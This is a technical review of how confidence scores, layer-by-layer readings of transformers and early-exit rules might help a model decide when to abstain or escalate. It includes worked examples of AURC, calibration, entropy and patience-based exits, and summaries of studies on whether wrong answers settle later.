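# Internal confidence signals for deciding when a model should abstain or escalate

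## How a system decides whether to answer, and how its layers are read

A machine-learning system abstains when it withholds its answer to an input. It may stop there, or it may escalate by passing the input to a human, a stronger model or a further checking step. To pick out the inputs it should not answer alone, a system usually relies on a confidence score, a number that should be high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong. The standard score comes from the model's final output. But a neural network computes its answer in layers, and researchers can read a provisional answer after each one. Engineers first used these readings for early exit, which saves computation by stopping at an intermediate layer once the provisional answer meets a confidence rule. The readings might also predict errors. Perhaps when the final answer is wrong, the provisional answers stay spread over several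 options for more layers than when it is right, or change late. If so, internal signals, which draw on the intermediate layers and not only on the final output, could help a system decide when to abstain or escalate.

Research on internal confidence signals draws on the theory of abstention and on methods for reading a language model's layers. The theory goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character-recognition machines, and the methods date from about 2020.

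### A predictor and a gate

A selective classifier is a pair (f, g), where f is a predictor that produces an answer and g is a gate that outputs 1 to return the answer or 0 to withhold it (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026, *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*). In practice, the gate returns the answer when a confidence score reaches a threshold, and the hard part is getting a good score.

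The most common score is the maximum softmax probability. A classifier's last step produces a raw number, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest is the score, and it requires no computation beyond what produced the answer. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses this score on cervical smears. The system keeps a chosen fraction of its predictions, those with the highest class probability, and defers the rest.

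Two quantities describe how such a system performs: coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, also lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) shows this curve for a network that sorts small photographs into 100 categories. The network's error rate was about 29% when it answered for every image and about 6% when it answered only for the half with the highest maximum softmax probability.

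Geifman and colleagues also proposed summarizing the curve by the area under it, or AURC. For N test questions, AURC is the average of the error rates among the top 1, the top 2 and so on up to all N answers, ranked from most to least confident. A lower AURC is better.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets two wrong. One confidence score ranks the errors 9th and 10th, and another ranks them 2nd and 5th.

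| Answers kept | Selective risk, errors 9th and 10th | Selective risk, errors 2nd and 5th |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% |
| 5 | 0% | 40% |
| 6 | 0% | 33% |
| 7 | 0% | 29% |
| 8 | 0% | 25% |
| 9 | 11% | 22% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% |
| AURC (average) | 0.031 | 0.277 |

Both columns use the same model and answers, so they agree when the model answers everything. At 80% coverage, one column has no errors and the other has two errors in eight answers. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, provides a useful baseline, which is to withhold answers in random order. The expected selective risk then equals the overall error rate at any coverage, so a random score here would have an AURC of about 0.20. The score in the right-hand column does worse, with an AURC of 0.277. AURC penalizes confident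 mistakes heavily, and the single error in 2nd place accounts for 0.193 of that total because it raises the risk in every later row of the table.

The other common summary is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score (a lower confidence) than a randomly chosen right one. Two wrong and eight right answers make 16 pairs. The good score orders all 16 correctly, for an AUROC of 1. With the bad score, the error in 2nd place gets a higher risk score than one right answer and the error in 5th place than three, so the AUROC is 4/16, or 0.25, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

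The two measures can disagree because AURC mixes the quality of the ranking with the accuracy of the model. A model that gets 3% of questions wrong and has random confidence scores gets an AURC of about 0.03, practically the same as the perfect ranking above. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the best AURC that any score could have reached with the same answers. The remainder, called the excess AURC, is 0 for the good score in the table and 0.246 for the bad one. AUROC avoids this mixing, but Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, caution that a higher AUROC does not always go with better accuracy across coverage levels. Raw AURC is safest for comparing two scores on the same model and the same questions.

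### What a wrong answer costs

The threshold still has to be chosen. Chow's method, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) traces to a 1970 paper, assigns one penalty to a wrong answer and another to an abstention. If these penalties are 10 and 1, and an answer has probability p of being right, then the average penalty for answering is 10 × (1 − p), which is less than 1 only when p exceeds 0.9. So the system should answer above 0.9 and abstain below it. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the abstention penalty to the error penalty.

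Under the rule, the gate only has to determine whether each input's true probability is above or below the threshold. With a cost ratio of 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it then makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

Escalation changes the calculation slightly because the reviewer can also be wrong. If a human reviewer costs 1 per case and errs 2% of the time, and a wrong answer costs 10, the expected cost of escalating is 1 + 10 × 0.02 = 1.2, and the confidence threshold for answering falls to 0.88. Escalating is never worth the fee if the reviewer errs as often as the model.

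In many settings nobody can state the costs in the same unit. A hospital, for example, may find it hard to express the harm of a missed tumour in minutes of a doctor's time. Franc and colleagues describe two ways around this: fix a tolerable error rate and answer as many cases as possible within it, or fix the share of cases to answer and minimise the error rate. They proved that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's cost rule, which is to answer when the conditional risk of error falls below a threshold (with a possible coin toss exactly at the threshold). Only the threshold differs. A useful score therefore only has to rank inputs in the same order as their probability of error, even if it doesn't equal that probability.

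### Calibration and ranking

A threshold of 0.9 makes sense only if a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right, a property called calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct if the model is calibrated. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

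Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were badly overconfident. A five-layer network of an older design had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had an average confidence far above its accuracy. Their explanation is that a large network can get nearly all its training examples right, after which the training objective still rewards it for pushing its probabilities towards 1. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

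A well-calibrated score can still be useless for abstention. If all ten answers from the earlier example score 0.8 and eight are right, confidence matches accuracy exactly and the calibration error is zero, but the gate can't use the score to choose which answers to withhold. Eusebi and colleagues make this point about constant scores, and *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same example of a calibrated classifier that need not be accurate. If the eight right answers instead score 0.35 and the two wrong ones score 0.15, the calibration error is high (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.55), but any threshold between the two scores withholds only the wrong answers.

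Ranking is also harder to repair than calibration. A developer can fix calibration afterwards by passing the scores through a function fitted on labelled data, but if that function preserves their order, the system answers the same inputs at any given coverage. Rabanser and Papernot prove this and then examine temperature scaling, the most popular such repair, which divides all the logits by one fitted constant before the softmax. With more than two possible answers, this can reorder some inputs, though not by much. In their experiments on three image classifiers, it consistently reduced the calibration error but left the distance from a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most. Some repairs, such as replacing every score in a bin with the bin's average, harm the ranking because they create ties, and the order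 among tied inputs is arbitrary.

Setting the threshold correctly requires either calibrated confidence or labelled data from which to choose it. Conformal methods are one way to use such data, and they guarantee an average error rate. Catching more errors at the same coverage requires a better ranking of inputs by confidence, which rescaling the final confidence does little to provide. A better ranking needs additional information about the input, and Rabanser and Papernot list a small trained model that maps the network's hidden representations to a confidence estimate as one possible source. This is the statistical argument for looking at intermediate layers, but it doesn't establish whether those layers contain information about errors that the final probabilities lack.

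### Reading a transformer layer by layer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector after any layer is the sum of the original token vector and all updates so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector and multiplies it by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits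 into probabilities for the next token.

Because the residual stream keeps the same size throughout, the final step also runs on the vector from any earlier layer. This is the logit lens:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h)),

where h is the vector after some layer, norm is the model's final normalization and W is the unembedding matrix. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Then came shallow guesses, such as words of the right grammatical type, and after them better guesses that converged on the final output, often well before the last layer.

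One of the post's examples shows that an answer that settles late isn't necessarily wrong. The text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated all but the last word. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word became its top guess only in the very last layers.

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents information in the same coordinates as the final layer, which is not guaranteed. The additive design encourages this, since it is easiest for a layer to leave most of the vector unchanged, but a network could compute the same outputs while rotating the coordinates at every step. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found models on which the method largely fails. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, two openly available language models, the top guess in more than half of the layers was often the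 input token rather than a plausible next word. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readings systematically favoured some words over others. Averaged over a large body of text, they differed from the final output by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, on a standard measure of distance between distributions. By the same measure, a small model and one about 75 times its size from the same family differed by less than 0.01 bits.

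The tuned lens modifies the logit lens by adding a trained correction for each layer. Before applying the final step, it multiplies the layer's vector by a fitted matrix and adds a fitted constant vector. Training adjusts only these corrections, not the model, to bring each layer's reading as close as possible to the model's final output. Across the models in the study, the tuned lens's readings were less biased than the logit lens's and predicted the next token better.

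The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final output, not the correct answer. This matters for abstention because the lens never learns which answers are right, so any sign of error in its readings has to come from the model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarizes a drawback of this training target, which is that on questions requiring an unstated intermediate step, the lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer and miss the intermediate concept. This could make a model look settled earlier than it is.

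A newer method, the Jacobian lens, is meant to avoid this. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) measured how a small change in the vector at each layer shifts the final vectors, at the same position and at later ones. They averaged the effect over a thousand prompts and used the resulting matrix in place of all the remaining layers. The readings are still noisy in roughly the first third of a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the logit and tuned lenses mainly estimate the next token, whereas the Jacobian lens shows how a representation influences the model's outputs more broadly. Its readings are therefore less natural to treat as a provisional answer to a particular question.

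### Measuring how spread out a provisional answer is

Each reading is a probability distribution, and Shannon entropy measures its spread. The entropy is the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. For a four-option question on which a layer's reading is (0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02), the terms are 0.095, 0.150, 0.105 and 0.078, and the entropy is about 0.43 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Four equally likely options give the maximum, ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. Repeating the calculation after every layer gives the layerwise entropy, a curve that usually falls as the provisional answer becomes more definite.

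Unlike the maximum softmax probability, entropy depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. A reading that gives 0.6 to one option and 0.4 to another has an entropy of 0.67. If the 0.4 is instead split equally among three options, the entropy is 1.11, although the top probability is still 0.6.

Raw entropy values are not comparable between studies that compute probabilities over different sets of tokens. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) applies the softmax only to the letters that label the choices in a multiple-choice question. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) computes entropy over the whole vocabulary, separately for the attention update, the feed-forward update and the residual stream at each layer. An entropy of 1.39 nats means the model is completely undecided among four letters. With GPT-2's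 vocabulary the maximum would be about 10.8 nats, so the same value would indicate a fairly concentrated distribution.

Entropy also doesn't show which option is ahead. A layer that puts 0.90 on option B and a later layer that puts 0.90 on option C can have the same entropy, even though the provisional answer has changed. Prediction depth, the layer after which the top answer no longer changes, reflects that reversal but not how narrow the lead was. Neither measures whether the answer is correct. A model that has learned a common misconception can settle on the wrong option in an early layer, with very low entropy.

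### Three reasons to abstain

The simplest reason to abstain is that the answer is probably wrong. Coverage, selective risk and AUROC apply directly to this case because anyone with an answer key can count the errors. Some errors come from gaps in what the model learned, and a stronger model may get those questions right. Others come from ambiguous inputs, such as a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Escalating those to a stronger model helps little unless it also has more information.

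An input may instead be unfamiliar, meaning unlike the data developers used to fit the model or its threshold. The answer could still be correct, but the error rates measured earlier are now a poor guide to how likely that is. Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs and on tissue slides from a hospital system that had not supplied the training data. As the inputs moved further from the training data, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below that of a perfect ranking. The classifiers made errors with high confidence, so the gate accepted them.

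Finally, a question may have no answer. If someone asks a model which king ruled France in 1950 and offers four names, every choice is wrong, and Chow's rule would call for abstention under any plausible penalty for abstaining. The softmax cannot represent this because it divides a total probability of 1 among the four names. The maximum softmax probability is therefore at least 0.25, and it may be much higher if one name is more strongly associated with France. Escalating to a stronger model helps only if that model can reject the question, and it is often better to ask the user what they meant.

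## Early-exit rules and what they were built to predict

Engineers designed early exit to save computation, not to decide whether a system should answer. If no intermediate layer meets the exit rule, the system returns the final layer's answer, however uncertain it is. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing* (2022) divides the rules into three families, which use one layer's confidence, several layers together, or a component that learns when to stop. Whether a rule's score could also support abstention depends largely on what its designers trained it to predict.

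### Exit when entropy is low

*BranchyNet* (2017) uses an early version of the entropy rule. It adds classifiers, called exits, at several points along a network. When an input reaches an exit, the classifier produces a probability for each possible answer, and the system computes the entropy of those probabilities. If the entropy is below the threshold set for that exit, the system returns the most probable answer and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise the input continues to the next exit.

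*DeeBERT* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2020) applied the rule to BERT, a transformer that developers adapt to tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. It added a classifier after every layer and cut running time by up to about 40% with little loss of quality.

Suppose a 12-layer model chooses among three labels and exits once the entropy of its prediction falls below 0.3 nats. After layer 3, the label probabilities are (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), with an entropy of 0.90. After layer 6, they are (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), with an entropy of 0.52. After layer 8, they are (0.95, 0.03, 0.02), and the entropy falls below the threshold for the first time, to 0.23. The model answers there and skips the last four layers. A higher threshold would skip more layers but accept less certain answers.

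In *EdgeBERT*, Tambe, Hooper and colleagues (2020) built a chip for small devices around this rule. Their system uses the entropy after the first layer to predict at which layer the input will exit, then lowers the chip's voltage and clock speed so that it finishes just in time. This used up to 7 times less energy than running every layer. They state the rule's assumption that lower entropy implies greater confidence that the answer is correct.

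How far that holds depends on how the classifiers are trained. *RomeBERT* (2021) describes DeeBERT's training as two stages. Developers first train the whole model and its final classifier on labelled examples, then freeze those parts and train the intermediate classifiers on the same labels. The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label, so a probability of 0.95 incurs a penalty of 0.05, and a probability of 0.05 incurs a penalty of 3.0. If similar inputs carry different labels, the classifier minimises its average penalty by matching its probabilities to the proportions of those labels. Low entropy at such an exit is therefore connected to correctness, at least on data like the training data, though the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found in final layers can weaken the connection.

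A fall in entropy between two layers doesn't prove that the answer improved. In *BERT Loses Patience*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020) tracked entropy and errors across the layers of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Average entropy kept falling with depth, but the error rate rose after layer 10 of 12. Researchers call this overthinking, meaning that later layers spoil answers that earlier layers had right. In *EPEE*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in BERT on clinical notes about dietary supplements, where accuracy peaked at layer 4 but entropy was lowest at the last layer. These are averages over many inputs, so entropy at a single layer may still rank inputs well.

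### Exit when successive layers agree

A single classifier can be confidently wrong. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues wait until several classifiers in a row give the same top answer. The system keeps a counter:

count after layer i = count after layer i − 1, plus 1, if the top answer is unchanged; otherwise 0.

The system exits when the counter reaches a chosen number, called the patience. With a patience of 3 and top answers A, B, B, B, B, it exits after layer 5, when four layers in a row have agreed on B. (Zhan and colleagues start their counter at 1, so the same setting would exit one layer earlier.)

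With a patience of 6, ALBERT ran 1.57 times as fast and did slightly better than the full model, averaging 85.1 against 84.4 on the development sets of eight language tasks. The rule could raise accuracy because it sometimes stopped before later layers replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. BERT also ran faster but lost a little accuracy. For example, it scored 83.6% against the full model's 84.5% on a large test of whether one sentence follows from another. Zhou and colleagues suggest that BERT's intermediate layers did worse because pretraining had never connected them to an output.

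The claim most relevant to abstention is that agreement between layers is evidence that an answer is correct. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the layers make their mistakes independently. Suppose five classifiers are each wrong 20% of the time on a yes-or-no task. If their errors are independent, all five are right with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.328, and all five are wrong with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. A unanimous answer is then wrong about once in a thousand cases. If the classifiers always err together, they are always unanimous, and the unanimous answer is wrong 20% of the time.

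Zhou and colleagues' proof that patience can improve accuracy assumes that layers err independently, so it multiplies their error rates to get the probability of a run of wrong answers. Real layers are more likely to err together, because each one adds an update to the vector it receives, and its classifier therefore receives much of the same information as the previous one. Xin and colleagues observed that predictions from different layers are highly correlated, and that other layers are therefore unlikely to correct a wrong one.

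In the patience study's simulation, where classifiers erred at random, the best patience was about 3, but the real 12-layer model did best at 6 or 7. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to real classifiers improving with depth, whereas the simulated ones were all equally accurate. They add that with low patience, some inputs exit by accident before the layers have reached a stable answer. Correlated errors would also raise the best patience, because a longer run of agreement would be needed for the same assurance.

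### Three measures for generated text

A language model makes a new prediction for every token it writes, so it has to apply an early-exit rule each time. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) tested three such rules in T5, a Google model with eight decoder layers.

The softmax measure is the gap between the two highest token probabilities at the current layer. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20, the gap is 0.50. Unlike entropy, the gap does not depend on how the model divides the remaining 0.10 among the other tokens.

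The hidden-state measure compares the vector after a layer with the vector after the previous layer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A value near 1 suggests that the vector has stopped changing much. Because the measure doesn't use the vocabulary, it doesn't show which token the model is about to write or whether another token is nearly as likely.

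For the remaining measure, Schuster and colleagues trained a small linear classifier to read the vector and estimate whether exiting now would be safe. Its training target for layer i is

target = 1 if the top token at layer i is the top token at the final layer; otherwise 0.

This target doesn't take the correct token into account. If the final layer would output a false date and layer 3 already ranks the same date first, the classifier is trained to treat layer 3 as a good place to stop.

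Schuster and colleagues also use the full model as the standard when they set the threshold. They choose it with a statistical test that limits how far the early-exit text may differ, on average, from the full model's text. The test is convenient because it needs only prompts, but without correct answers it can't measure how often the model is wrong. They also offer a version that uses reference answers to limit how much worse the early-exit text may be than the full model's, though it still allows every error that the full model makes.

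The approach worked well for its intended purpose. The researchers tested an ideal rule that looks ahead to the final layer and exits as soon as the current layer's top token matches the final one. When summarizing news articles, this rule used an average of 1.53 of the 8 layers per token and lost almost no quality. Practical rules saved less. The researchers tested them under two limits on how much summaries could differ from the full model's. Under the stricter limit, the softmax gap used 5.73 layers on average, the trained classifier 7.16 and hidden-state similarity all 8. Under the looser limit, they used 2.62, 4.51 and 7.97. Hidden-state similarity was therefore a weak guide even to agreement with the final layer, at least for this task.

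An exit threshold that suits early exit may not suit abstention. When Schuster and colleagues altered a token near the start of a summary, the whole text suffered more than when they altered one near the end, since more tokens followed it. They therefore lower the exit threshold as the text gets longer, which helps keep the text close to the full model's. But in a worked calculation the answer often comes last, so an abstention rule should be at least as strict at the end as at the beginning.

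### Exit heads that learn from the model itself

In *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference with Dynamic Self-Speculative Decoding*, Valade (2024) added four small output networks, called heads, to each of six Pythia language models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The heads read predictions from the model's layers. Valade trained them to bring their probabilities closer to the full model's, leaving the original model unchanged.

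To set the thresholds, Valade counts a head's prediction as correct if its top token is the same as the full model's. A setting of 95% therefore means that at least 95% of the predictions above the threshold matched the full model on the calibration data. Of the three confidence scores Valade compared, entropy was better than the top probability or the gap between the top two probabilities at separating predictions that matched the full model from those that didn't, on all six models.

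Some heads began as copies of the model's final output step, which makes them roughly a logit lens with further training. After training, these heads tended to be overconfident even when they were wrong, while heads that began with random weights had higher entropy on uncertain predictions. Low entropy in an untrained reading could therefore come partly from the way the layer is read, so a study that uses such readings to predict errors has to test them against real answers.

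### Agreement is not correctness

Suppose a full model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and its early-exit version gives the same answer to 98 of them. The early-exit version then makes between 18 and 22 errors. It makes 18 if it correctly answers two questions the full model got wrong, and 22 if it misses two the full model got right. In every case the exit rule has worked as intended, with 98% agreement, even though about a fifth of the answers are wrong.

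Even a perfect predictor of agreement would hardly help. If the system withheld exactly the two answers that differ from the full model's, the other 98 would contain between 18 and 20 errors, for a selective risk between 18.4% and 20.4%. The system would lose 2% of its coverage with little change in risk, because the early and final layers agree on nearly all the errors.

Valade's results include cases of this. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% at full depth and 29.1% with exits set to 95% agreement, so about 71% of its answers were wrong either way. On a two-choice test of what a pronoun refers to, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 36.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and its score was the same at every agreement setting Valade reports.

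The rules differ in how much correct answers enter into them at all:

| Rule | What the layer readings learn from | What the exit decision aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy threshold (Xin and colleagues) | True labels | A good trade-off between speed and accuracy |
| Patience (Zhou and colleagues) | True labels | A good trade-off between speed and accuracy |
| Three measures for text (Schuster and colleagues) | Reference texts | Closeness to the full model, or little extra error beyond it |
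| Imitating heads (Valade) | The full model's probabilities | The same top token as the full model |

In the first two rows, confidence at exit is meant to predict whether the answer matches the true label, and anyone with labelled data can check how often it does. The measures of Schuster and colleagues fall between predicting the true label and predicting agreement with the full model. The softmax gap should carry some information about the right token because the intermediate layers' predictions are trained on reference texts, even though the exit threshold is set to maintain agreement. Only the exit classifier is trained directly to predict agreement.

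A score from a head trained to imitate the full model can still help predict errors. If the full model divides its probability almost evenly between two answers, a head that imitates it well will do the same, and its entropy will be high. But a perfect copy of the final probabilities adds no information to them. An imitating head can improve on the maximum softmax probability only through differences between the copy and the original, or through changes in the readings between layers, and the heads' designers had no reason to preserve either.

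### Hopeless inputs

Training on true labels still doesn't turn a good exit rule into a good abstention rule. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, worked out when an ideal system should stop:

stop at exit m if its answer is right, or if no exit from m onwards gives the right answer.

The second condition covers what they call futile inputs, images that no exit will ever get right. Further computation on these is wasted, so the system should stop immediately. A score trained on this rule should therefore be high both for inputs the model has already solved and for inputs it will never solve. But an abstention rule has to separate these two groups, so that the system answers the first and abstains or escalates on the second.

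A calibrated classifier assigns low confidence to a futile input, so the input goes through every layer and is still misclassified at the end. This wastes computation in an early-exit system, but the low confidence is the signal an abstention rule requires.

Kubaty and colleagues tested the difference on image classifiers by training small networks to predict the ideal stopping decision from the probabilities at the current and earlier exits. With one classifier and 100 image categories, at a quarter of the full computation, accuracy was 71.4% with the original confidence scores, 71.9% after temperature scaling and 73.3% with the new stopping scores. The stopping scores gave the highest accuracy even though their average calibration error was 0.15, compared with 0.02 after temperature scaling and 0.21 for the original scores. In another test, the researchers deliberately made a calibrated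 network overconfident, and it then achieved a better balance of computation and accuracy.

Developers who want to reuse such a system for abstention could split the stopping score into its two parts, with one predictor estimating whether the current answer is right and another estimating whether any later layer will get it right. An input that scores low on both is a natural candidate for escalation, since running the rest of the same model probably won't help. However, the two scores don't predict whether a stronger model would help. Kubaty and colleagues note that each model in a chain is often far larger than the one before, and that predicting the failures of a much larger model would itself take a powerful predictor.

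### When early convergence might indicate reliability

An answer that settles early could still be more likely to be right, most plausibly because some inputs are easy. If a question closely resembles many training examples, the early layers may be enough to answer it, and the answer is probably correct. Difficulty would then both delay convergence and cause errors, so a convergence signal could predict errors even though nobody trained it to.

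Agreement between label-trained exits can provide additional evidence that a prediction is correct, to the extent that the layers draw on different features. If a classifier at layer 4 relies mostly on individual words and one at layer 9 on how the sentence fits together, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two near-copies. Real layers presumably lie between the two extremes in the five-classifier example.

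Early convergence could also mean that the model has reached an answer too soon. It may classify "The food was hardly what I would call excellent" as a positive review after a few layers because of the word "excellent", with later layers doing too little to change the result. A common misconception can have the same effect. On a question that takes several steps, a very early answer might even be a warning sign, because the model has had few layers to work through the steps.

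To find out which of these effects dominates, researchers have to compare the error rates of answers that settled at different depths, using a measure such as prediction depth. They can't tell from savings in computation. The comparison is most useful among answers with similar final confidence, because otherwise early convergence may just be another sign of high final confidence.

### Newer models leave less to skip

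Most early-exit research used models in which many layers changed the answer little. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this is still true of newer language models and found that early exit has generally become less effective.

At each layer, the early-exit adaptability score combines the share of layers that an exit there would skip (8/32, or 0.25, for layer 24 of 32) with the cosine similarity between that layer's logits and the final logits, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It raises each quantity to a power that sets its weight, multiplies the two, and averages the products over all layers but the last. With equal weights, a 32-layer model would score about 0.67 if every layer's logits matched the final logits perfectly and about 0.47 if every layer's cosine similarity were zero, so differences of a few hundredths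 matter.

Wei and colleagues also ran an ideal exit rule that is given the final logits in advance. It stops at the first layer whose logits are similar enough to the final logits. For each model, they picked the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five percentage points. The tests included 100 prompts each from MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems.

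| Model | Adaptability score | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.52 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.46 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.47 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

The decline is clearest from Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, to Llama 3, released a year later. Other recent models, including Gemma3 at 0.42 and Ministral3-8B at 0.44, also scored below Llama 2. But the trend has large exceptions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, from 2025, had the highest score, and Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 0.36 in the second generation to 0.51 in the third. Qwen2-7B got only 24% on MMLU at full depth, about what guessing among four options would give, so its results are weak evidence about models that know the answers.

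Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to better training and new architectures, which leave fewer redundant layers. They followed one model, Pythia-12B, through its training. At first, each layer's similarity to the final layer rose steadily with depth. By the end of training, similarity stayed low through the middle layers and rose only in later ones, which suggests that the middle layers had come to perform distinct computations. Comparing two versions of Qwen3-4B, they found that training it to follow instructions moved convergence to even later layers. Convergence also came later in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, than in dense transformers. Larger models, however, usually had more redundant layers.

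These results don't prove that newer models settle on a prediction later. The study read intermediate layers as the logit lens does, so low similarity may reflect only the kind of coordinate mismatch that Belrose and colleagues found in older models. Similarity also depends on training. A version of Llama3-8B trained for early exit scored 0.54, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary one. Training helps explain the contrast with Schuster and colleagues' ideal rule, which skipped about four fifths of the layers, because they had trained every layer of their model to produce readable output. Their rule also required only the same top token, not similar logits across the whole vocabulary.

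Late convergence could make some abstention signals coarser. If nearly every answer in a 32-layer model settles within the last four layers, prediction depth has only four common values, and many right and wrong answers will tie. Entropy varies continuously, so it avoids this limit, but its curve may be high and flat for most of the model's depth. However, if each layer does more distinct work, a late change of answer might reveal more about real difficulty than it did in a model with many layers that do little.

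Perhaps more importantly, Wei and colleagues found that in almost all the models, the similarity of a layer's vector to the final vector varied little from input to input, and they conclude that this pattern depends mainly on the model. Such a measure is unlikely to separate right answers from wrong ones well, although small differences could still be informative if they are consistent. The logit readings varied more in some models. Wei and colleagues didn't test whether any of this variation predicts errors, because they measured success by closeness to the final layer, as most early-exit research on language models does.

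## Observational studies of whether wrong answers settle later

The simplest way to test whether late convergence predicts errors is to mark a model's answers against an answer key and compare the layer readings for right and wrong answers. Most of these studies compute a fixed score or curve for each answer and use the key only to compare the two groups, not to train an error detector. Researchers first studied image classifiers, where the differences were fairly large, and later found weaker and less consistent differences in language models.

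### Disagreement between layers in image classifiers

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, attached six small internal classifiers to ordinary image networks, at points between 15% and 90% of the full computation. In one version they froze the original network and trained only the added classifiers on the true labels, so the network's final predictions stayed the same. Their main example was VGG-16, a standard network, which sorted small photographs into 200 categories with 59% accuracy.

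For 16% of the test photographs, at least one internal classifier gave the right label but the final classifier did not. These cases made up about two fifths of the network's errors, and in other networks the share reached about half. Kaya and colleagues call this the destructive effect of overthinking, as distinct from the wasteful effect of computing further layers when an early answer is already right. The count overstates how many errors could be avoided in practice, because it includes a right label from any of six classifiers and nobody knows in advance which one to trust. Still, the layers often disagree when the final answer is wrong.

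Another test used a network that an attacker had trained to label any image with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was still right 87% of the time, while the final classifier was right only 12% of the time.

To measure the disagreement, they proposed a confusion score:

confusion = Σᵢ ‖p_final − pᵢ‖₁,

where pᵢ is the list of probabilities from internal classifier i, p_final is the list from the final classifier, and the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the final probabilities for three labels are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). An internal classifier with (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) adds 0.6 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.2 to the score, and one with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) adds only 0.2. The researchers then subtract the average score on the training images and divide by the standard deviation.

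Kaya and colleagues found that on VGG-16, right answers had an average confusion score of −0.29 and wrong ones 0.71, a gap of one standard deviation. Final confidence averaged 0.93 for right answers and 0.71 for wrong ones, a gap of less than one standard deviation. Of the 4,135 wrong answers, 228 (5.5%) had a lower confusion score than the average right answer, while 980 (24%) had higher final confidence than the average right answer.

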